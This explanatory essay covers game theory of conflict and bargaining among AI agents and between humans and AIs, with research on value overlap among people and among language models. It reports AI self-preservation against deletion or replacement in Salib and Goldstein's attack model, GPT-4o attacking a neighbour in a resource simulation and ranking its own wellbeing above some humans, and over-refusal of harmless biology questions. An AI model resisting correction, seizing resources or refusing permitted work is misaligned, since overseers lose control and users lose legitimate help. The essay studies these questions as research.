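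Disclosure is harder when it also reveals a weakness. An agent might have to show its defences to prove how strong they are, which would help the other agent defeat them. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a bargain. Or one agent could disclose everything after the other had made a binding commitment not to exploit the information.

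Partial progress could make conflict worse, because an agent whose commitments have become more believable may threaten others more often and will have to carry out some of those threats. Agents could agree in advance on a fallback procedure in case the demands they first commit to are incompatible. Designers could also give an AI a "surrogate goal", so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against something its designers value. If someone then carried out the harmless threat, no real harm would follow.

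Clifton expects conflict to be hardest to avoid while AI is still developing. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Even if they could build a more transparent successor, a rival might gain a decisive lead in the meantime. Some advanced systems might also be so complex that others could find out how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of compute. Training could also produce agents that prefer conflict. If it selects the systems that do best relative to their opponents, it may favour those that give up some of their own score to reduce another's.

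### Gains from different priorities

So far the agents have bargained over one resource. When there are two and the agents value them differently, both can do better than an even split, as in the Apple–Pear game. Suppose they have 100 units of energy and 100 hectares of land to divide. The paperclip maker values a unit of energy at 3 points and a hectare at 1, and the stamp maker values them the other way round. Dividing both resources evenly gives each agent 200 points, but each gets 300 if the paperclip maker takes all the energy and the stamp maker takes all the land.

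Each would still prefer to have everything, which is worth 400 points, but the trade leaves both with more to lose from a fight.

The agents need to know each other's priorities to find the trade, but each has a reason to hide them. If the stamp maker pretends to care about energy, it can ask for more in return for giving energy up. Fearon notes that political scientists have proposed private information as a reason why states fail to link one dispute with another.

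The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges that different moral views make possible. For example, one person might care a great deal about farm animals and less about poverty, while another has the opposite priorities. If the first gives money to a charity for the poor and the second stops eating meat, both may think they have made the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind. Each has to trust that the other will keep the agreement and would not have done their part without it.

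### Merging two goals into one

Agents that can redesign themselves could replace their two goals with a joint one. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AI systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This would solve the commitment problem, since the successor would have no separate interest in breaking the treaty. The agents must still prevent each other from cheating while they build the successor, and bargain over its goal.

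A common proposal is that the successor should maximise a weighted sum of the two utility functions. Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of its output and they have agreed on an 80–20 split. A successor that gives the paperclip maker's utility twice the weight of the stamp maker's will make 80 paperclips and 20 stamps. The bargain therefore sets the exchange rate between the two agents' utilities, which their preferences alone don't determine.

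But if both utilities are proportional to output, a weighted sum cannot secure the split. The successor would make only paperclips or only stamps, whichever had the greater weight, and with equal weights every mix would score the same. The agents would have to write the split into the successor's goal. For example, if its goal were to maximise the number of stamps times the fourth power of the number of paperclips, it would make 80 paperclips and 20 stamps.

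A shared goal might not prevent every conflict. The forum post *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?* describes a hypothetical community whose members merge their utility functions and then divide up the work. They become specialists who can't follow one another's reasoning, and each group may be tempted to impose its view where their fields overlap.

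For example, suppose two agents both want as many paperclips as possible and don't care who makes them. The first is certain that machine X makes one paperclip per unit of energy and machine Y only 0.4. The second is certain of the reverse. They have 100 units of energy, the first would win a fight with probability 0.8, and fighting would reduce the total output by 10 paperclips. The first agent expects 78 paperclips from a fight and 70 from an even split of the energy, so it would rather fight.

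Fearon's argument applies here too, since both agents prefer to avoid a fight if X gets between about 63 and 97 units. But unlike the paperclip maker and the stamp maker, they can also find out who is right. If they can test both machines using 5 units and will accept the result, both expect to end up with 95 paperclips. If they instead give 80 units to X, the first agent expects 88 paperclips and the second expects 52. The concern in the post is disputes that no such test can settle, because the specialists cannot understand or trust each other's evidence.

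### Whether more conflict of interest means more failed bargains

We might expect bargaining to fail more often when interests are more opposed. To test this, researchers need to measure how opposed they are, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a way to do so in the 1960s. We plot two agents' utilities on separate axes. On each axis, 0 is what the agent gets without an agreement, and 1 is the most it could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than without one. Each point in the square is a pair of demands, one from each agent. Axelrod's measure of conflict of interest is the fraction of the square in which the agents cannot both get what they demand.

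If one outcome is best for both agents, they can meet every pair of demands, and the measure is 0. If they divide 100 units of energy, get nothing without an agreement and have utility proportional to energy, they can meet only pairs of demands that add up to 1 or less, so the measure is 0.5. If their utility is instead the square root of energy, the measure falls to about 0.21. In the example with energy and land, it is 0.25. If the agents can also choose between agreements by lottery, the measure cannot exceed 0.5.

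The measure does not reflect how much the agents could lose by failing to agree. If they would fight without an agreement, the measure is 0.5 whether the paperclip maker's chance of winning is 0.8 or 0.99, although fighting would waste 20 units in the first case and only one in the second.

Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, tested the measure in an experiment. It was a good predictor of how long people took to reach an agreement, perhaps because people whose interests are sharply opposed have more to haggle over. It was not a good predictor of how often they failed to agree. This is a single experiment, but one might expect this result if Fearon is right that failure depends on what the parties know and whether they can trust each other.

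### Contracts between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to people and AI systems with different goals. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but could not be sure of winning a war. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can delete it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to replace it. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Legal punishment would not deter it, because it expects to be deleted anyway.

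The model treats humanity and the AIs as two players, each of which either attacks the other or leaves it alone. The table shows the payoffs without enforceable contracts and with long-run trade under court-enforced contracts.

| What the players do | Without contracts | With contracts and repeated trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
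| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without contracts, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the players face the same obstacle as Fearon's gunslingers. Either player could get 5,000 by being the only one to attack, so peace would have to be worth 10,000 in total for neither to be tempted to attack, but it is worth only 6,000.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In one version, people then exploit the AIs but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 from obeying and 1,000 from rebelling. People get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they left the AIs alone. But this arrangement is fragile. If a lone attacker gained 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give the AIs more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because honoring it lowers their payoff.

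The right to make contracts is different because both sides gain from using it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, for example. A court could enforce that exchange, but not a contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other, because no court would be left after a breach. The AI would also need the right to own property and to sue anyone who damaged that property. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

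Peace is then stable if each side expects the other to keep it, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium too. A player that trades with an attacker gets nothing, while one that attacks back gets 1,000. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each player, trading is the better choice only if the other player is at least 50% likely to trade as well. This threshold rises to 91% if trade is worth 5,100 and falls to 10% if it is worth 14,000. Contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like the Stag Hunt, which is easier to solve but still requires trust.

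The result also holds only if the players discount the future very little. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would only mean that more exchanges are needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3,000, which is less than the attacker's prize of 5,000. A 0.1% chance before each new exchange that trade will end for good has almost the same effect. The model also keeps the attacker's prize fixed however rich trade makes the two sides, when in reality there would be more to seize.

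Trade could end if AIs no longer need anything from people. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument would then fail, and that it does not cover an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably. They think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable long after AIs are better at everything, but, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a strong enough AI could gain more by taking its trading partners' resources. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) questions Salib about comparative advantage and about whether giving AIs rights could itself lead to war.

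Some evidence from people suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had broadly similar abilities, and neither side could expect to do without the other permanently.

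The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving legal rights to AIs that resist their owners, as an alternative to controlling them. It concedes that granting rights to systems because they show signs of having the wrong goals looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

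## How far values overlap among people and among AI systems

Agents that already want the same outcomes have less need for treaties and contracts. Psychologists have measured how similar people's values are across countries, AI researchers have begun to do the same for language models, and both report a lot of similarity. But they mostly compare stated values, and two agents that give identical answers because each wants the same thing for itself may still compete for it.

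### Value priorities across countries

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, examined whether people in different countries put the same values first. Respondents rated more than 50 values, such as honesty, social justice and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (supremely important). Schwartz and Bardi grouped 45 of the values into ten types and averaged the ratings within each type.

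Schwartz and Bardi's main samples came from 13 countries and were meant to resemble the general population, though some were narrow. The Chinese sample consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African one of employed white people in a single town. They checked the results against two larger sets of samples, one of about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries and the other of about 19,000 students from 54.

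In the 13 countries, benevolence came first on average. It covers qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, mainly towards people one is close to. Universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction (independence in thought and action) tied for second. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed in that order, and power, which includes wealth, came last.

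Schwartz and Bardi then compared each country's ten averages with those of the other countries in the same set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the general samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. Among the general samples, the correlations ranged from 0.80 for Chile to 0.97 for white South Africans.

The main exception was Africa, where the mean correlation for students was only 0.73. The black African samples rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Their answers were less reliable, so some of these respondents may have struggled with such abstract questions. But the African student samples had a mean correlation of 0.94 with the average for the rest of their region, so they seem to share a different order of priorities.

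All these correlations compare averages, which hide most of the variation between individuals. Suppose each person's ratings combine a pattern that everyone shares with a personal deviation that varies just as much. The correlation between two people's ratings is then about 0.5. If we average the ratings of 200 people in each of two countries, the personal deviations nearly cancel out, and the correlation between the countries rises to 0.995. Two countries can therefore have almost the same average priorities even if people within each country have quite different ones.

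Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies teach the values that help them function. A group whose members don't support one another would be full of conflict and might not survive, so parents and teachers encourage benevolence early and often. This would explain why people value cooperation within their own group, but it gives less reason to expect cooperation between groups. Schwartz and Bardi note that universalism could even threaten a group's solidarity during conflict with another group.

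### How far groups give the same answers

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used World Values Survey data from 86,272 people in 60 countries to estimate how many people in two groups gave similar answers, which a correlation between averages doesn't show. It covered 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten value types, moral attitudes, political views and trust in other people.

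Hanel and colleagues drew each group's answers as a bell curve and calculated how much of the two curves' area overlaps, which they call the percentage of common responses. If two averages differ by half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized difference, the curves share 80% of their area. The researchers also measured the gap between the two groups' median answers as a percentage of the whole scale, because groups can have little overlap and still be on the same side of a question.

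| Groups compared | Average percentage of common responses | Average gap between medians, as a percentage of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 84% | 14% |
| Religious denominations | 91% | 5% |
| Income groups | 96% | 4% |
| Education levels | 96% | 2% |
| Age groups | 96% | 4% |
| Women and men | 97% | 3% |

Countries differed more than any other groups, especially on sexual and personal morality. On a scale of how justifiable people find things such as abortion and homosexuality, Pakistan and the Netherlands had only 6% of responses in common, and their medians were 67% of the scale apart. Only 274 of the 41,821 comparisons had less than 50% of responses in common and medians more than half the scale apart, and all 274 were between countries. Hanel and colleagues found comparably high similarity in a separate dataset of 54,082 people from 29 European countries. Their World Values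 Survey data were the latest available in April 2015, so attitudes may have changed since.

A high percentage of common responses doesn't mean that individuals agree. Suppose half the people in each of two towns want a dam on the river they share, and half don't. The towns have 100% of their responses in common, but two people picked at random, one from each town, will disagree half the time. The 100% means that knowing which town someone lives in doesn't help us guess their view, but it doesn't tell us how similar any two people's utility functions are.

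### Agreeing that wealth matters but not who should have it

One question in the World Values Survey describes a person who thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things, and asks respondents how much they resemble that person. Two people who both answer "very much like me" share a value by the survey's measure, but each wants the money for themselves, so they are rivals if money is limited. Either would conflict less with someone who answered "not like me at all".

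Security can work the same way, since two countries might each rate it highly and buy weapons that make the other feel less safe. Ratings of "guiding principles in your own life" don't separate such indexical goals from goals that everyone could share, such as a stable climate.

Large differences in values don't necessarily produce a conflict of interest. Pakistan and the Netherlands can have different abortion laws without either country using up anything the other needs. If people in each country care only about the law where they live, their goals are separable. They have a conflict of interest if they also care about the other country's law, or if they have to write a single law for both.

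People can have reason to compete for wealth and influence even though power is at the bottom of Schwartz and Bardi's list, because they can want money for the sake of things they rate more highly, such as their family's safety. The argument about scarce resources requires only this instrumental interest.

The survey also doesn't make people choose between values. Two people can each give both honesty and wealth a 7, even if only one of them would give up a job rather than lie. To learn how agents trade one thing off against another, researchers have to make them choose.

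### Inferring a language model's utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B".

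There are 124,750 ways to pair 500 outcomes, so the researchers used a method that concentrates on the most informative pairs. They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues did not assign each outcome a single fixed utility. They represented it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

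P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, it chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated the means and variances from some of a model's choices and tested whether they predicted the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes.

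*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the method to seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the remaining choices on average, and at least 89% for every combination of model and topic. Utility functions therefore describe the answers of current language models well when researchers ask the question this way.

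### Whether larger models want the same outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models with one another. They calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of models' lists of 500 utilities, which is 1 if the utilities are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. The researchers suggest this is because developers train their models on much of the same text.

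If this trend continues, it could soften conflict between AI systems, but how much depends on which outcomes they value. Two models that both rate a reduction in poverty highly can work together toward it. Two models that both rate "You receive $500,000" highly also get a high similarity score, but if there is only one payment, they compete for it. The list contains many outcomes of this kind, including becoming a senior manager at Google and receiving a furnished apartment in New York.

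The choice of outcomes can also raise the similarity. Suppose two agents have unrelated utilities for 400 of the 500 outcomes, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 are obvious, and both agents give the same 50 a utility of 5 and the remaining 50 a utility of −5. The correlation across all 500 is still about 0.86. Nearly any agent trained on human writing would prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, so such agreement doesn't show that two models would agree about anything they might have to negotiate.

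Mazeika and colleagues also had a language model imitate well-known politicians and calculated the imitations' utilities. The correlation was 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump, the lowest of any pair. The real politicians may differ more or less than this. But since even the lowest correlation was above zero, a positive correlation between two sets of utilities doesn't rule out strong political opposition.

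GPT-4o's inferred preferences placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AI systems' wellbeing above that of certain people. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that would give them power through force, although a few capable models were exceptions. We can't assume that they would act on this dislike when resources run short, since GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in most trials of Masumori and Ikegami's energy simulation.

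### Scenarios that set two good values against each other

Models that agree about kayaks and asteroids may disagree when two reasonable values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave.

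Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write a user request for each pair that no answer could satisfy without giving up some of one value. They also had the models write two biased versions of each request, in which the user clearly favours one value or the other. In one example, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete requests, they had more than 410,000 scenarios and selected a varied set of about 300,000.

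Zhang and colleagues gave the scenarios to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for those that strongly oppose a value to 6 for those that strongly favour it. The researchers scored every model's answer on this scale for each of the scenario's two values. They measured disagreement among the models as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure.

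In more than 220,000 scenarios, or about 73%, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. In more than 70,000, or about 23%, most of the models diverged. The first figure is higher than the chance that two randomly chosen models disagree, because a scenario counts if even one of the 66 pairs among the twelve models disagrees. If one model gives an unusual answer and the other eleven agree, the scenario counts even though 55 of the 66 pairs agree. Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to be difficult, so neither figure measures how often models disagree in ordinary use.

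When the twelve models disagreed, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models expressed efficiency. For other values, such as business effectiveness, models did not differ consistently by developer.

Models from the same developer also disagreed. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found 20,790 scenarios that divided the Claude models and 26,295 that divided OpenAI's. OpenAI trains its models to follow a single published specification, so some of these disagreements may come from unclear instructions. All five OpenAI models broke the specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed little. The three models that judged compliance often disagreed with one another because they interpreted the rules differently.

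Some differences had little to do with values. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus.

These disagreements also rarely amount to conflicts of interest. If one model writes the overconfident paragraph for its user and another adds caveats for a different user, neither stops the other from answering as it prefers. Their interests would conflict if they had to write one paragraph together, or if each had preferences about what the other told its users. The study is therefore good evidence that models disagree, but not that they compete.

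This helps reconcile the study with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models' utilities are becoming more alike. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes many outcomes that are plainly good or bad, while the study's list consists entirely of hard choices. The same two models could look very similar on the first list and quite different on the second.

### Whether inferred preferences survive rewording

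If a model's preferences depended on how researchers worded the questions, comparing two models would reveal little about their goals. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels and rephrased the wording. They also placed the questions after long passages of unrelated programming work. The utilities from the different versions of the questions were highly correlated with each other, but not with randomly generated utilities.

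Other rewordings have had much larger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two logically equivalent versions of a choice, and collected 1,640 responses to each. Models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to the first version and 68.8% of responses to the second. This shows that a preference can survive many small changes and still depend on how someone describes the situation, although one pair of prompts doesn't show how often wording matters this much.

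*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries also changes with its deployment context. If so, a model might not have a single set of preferences to compare with another model's. Two copies of the same model could disagree when deployed in different roles.

Researchers have also questioned whether models hold some of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated "exchange rates" from the utilities and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries on GPT-4o, both with and without a neutral option. The model produced a ranking similar to the original when it had to favour one country, but consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when it could choose "neutral".

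Mazeika and colleagues' method partly accounts for indifference. They found that a model with no preference often picks the same letter every time, and averaging over both orders of the options turns this into an even split. But a slight preference in a forced choice can still produce a dramatic exchange rate. Suppose that saving ten times as many lives raises a model's utility by only 0.5, and that the square root in the formula above is 1. An exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life then means that the utility of one Japanese life is 0.5 higher than that of one American life. The model would choose the Japanese life over the American life 69% of the time.

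### Whether inferred preferences predict action

Preferences matter for conflict only if agents act on them. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies from many countries in which people's ratings of values were related to their behaviour, including how they voted, what they bought and whether they cooperated. They also found no sign in Finnish and Israeli data that people rated values highly just to make a good impression. These findings suggest that the ratings are informative, but a relationship between values and behaviour can be too weak to predict what one person will do.

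Mazeika and colleagues asked language models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance when there are many options. However, the models were only describing what they would do.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested twenty models from ten providers and required them to perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks, so the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues observed isn't limited to hypothetical choices.

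Similar tastes could cause conflict when two models have to divide a pile of work. If both preferred the same half, they couldn't both have it, whereas models with opposite tastes could each take the half they preferred.

Other studies found a weaker connection between preferences and action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, although those utilities had predicted the models' answers well. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between the values that language models state and the actions they choose.

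*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in strategic games, which are relevant to conflict because the result depends on what others do. It inferred each model's preferences from its moves and compared them with the model's answers to standard preference tests, which did not consistently explain how the models played. Instructing models to adopt personas with particular priorities produced recognisable differences in their broad priorities, but how much weight a model gave each priority varied from game to game.

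So far, a language model's answers to forced choices predict its other answers of the same kind well, but they predict its actions less reliably. We can't yet tell from two models' inferred utilities whether the models would share a resource or fight over it.

### What the evidence on people and on AI systems has in common

Schwartz and Bardi's correlation of 0.9 compares ten averages for whole populations, while Mazeika and colleagues compared individual models' utilities for 500 specific outcomes. A higher figure for the models therefore wouldn't show that AI systems agree more than people do. The units also differ, because a survey counts each person once, but a single model may have millions of copies in use.

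People probably share some values because they have similar needs and live in societies that depend on cooperation, and language models probably share some because they learn from much of the same text. Developers can change a model's preferences far more quickly than a society can change its members' values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Today's models are therefore similar partly because of choices that developers could reverse.

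None of these studies required respondents to divide something scarce. Survey respondents rated values or attitudes, and their answers did not affect what anyone else received. The models Mazeika and colleagues tested had to give up one outcome to get another, but the outcomes were hypothetical and nobody else was choosing. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios required a trade-off between two values within a single answer, not competition between two agents for the same energy. The scarcity experiments described earlier made agents compete but did not measure how similar their goals were.

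### Why nobody knows how often agents conflict

Researchers can't tell from surveys of values whether two agents have a conflict of interest. The surveys don't show how each agent ranks the same outcomes, described with names instead of "you" or "my family". They also don't show which of those outcomes are possible, and that determines whether one of them is best for both agents.

The second requirement can matter more than the agents' values. Suppose two agents each want 60 units of energy and have no use for more. Their interests conflict whenever there are fewer than 120 units to share. If the supply is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, they conflict 70% of the time, compared with 20% if the range is 100 to 200. The agents' goals are the same in both cases, so a survey of their values would give the same result.

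A general figure would also require a representative sample of agents and of the situations in which they meet. Researchers could in principle draw such a sample for people, although they would have to decide whether two strangers on different continents count as a pair. They can sample existing AI systems but not future ones. There is no population of all possible agents to sample, so a figure for them would depend on an assumption about how likely each utility function is.

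Counting wars, strikes or lawsuits would not solve the problem, because it would leave out every conflict of interest that ended in a bargain or with the weaker side giving in without a fight.

Researchers could still measure conflict of interest for particular agents and resources. For example, they could give pairs of people or models a fixed budget, have both rank the same ways of dividing it, and calculate Axelrod's measure of how incompatible their demands are. They could then vary the budget size and the similarity of the agents' goals separately. This would show how much each factor contributes to conflict among these agents, and whether their stated preferences predict what they do when there isn't enough for both.
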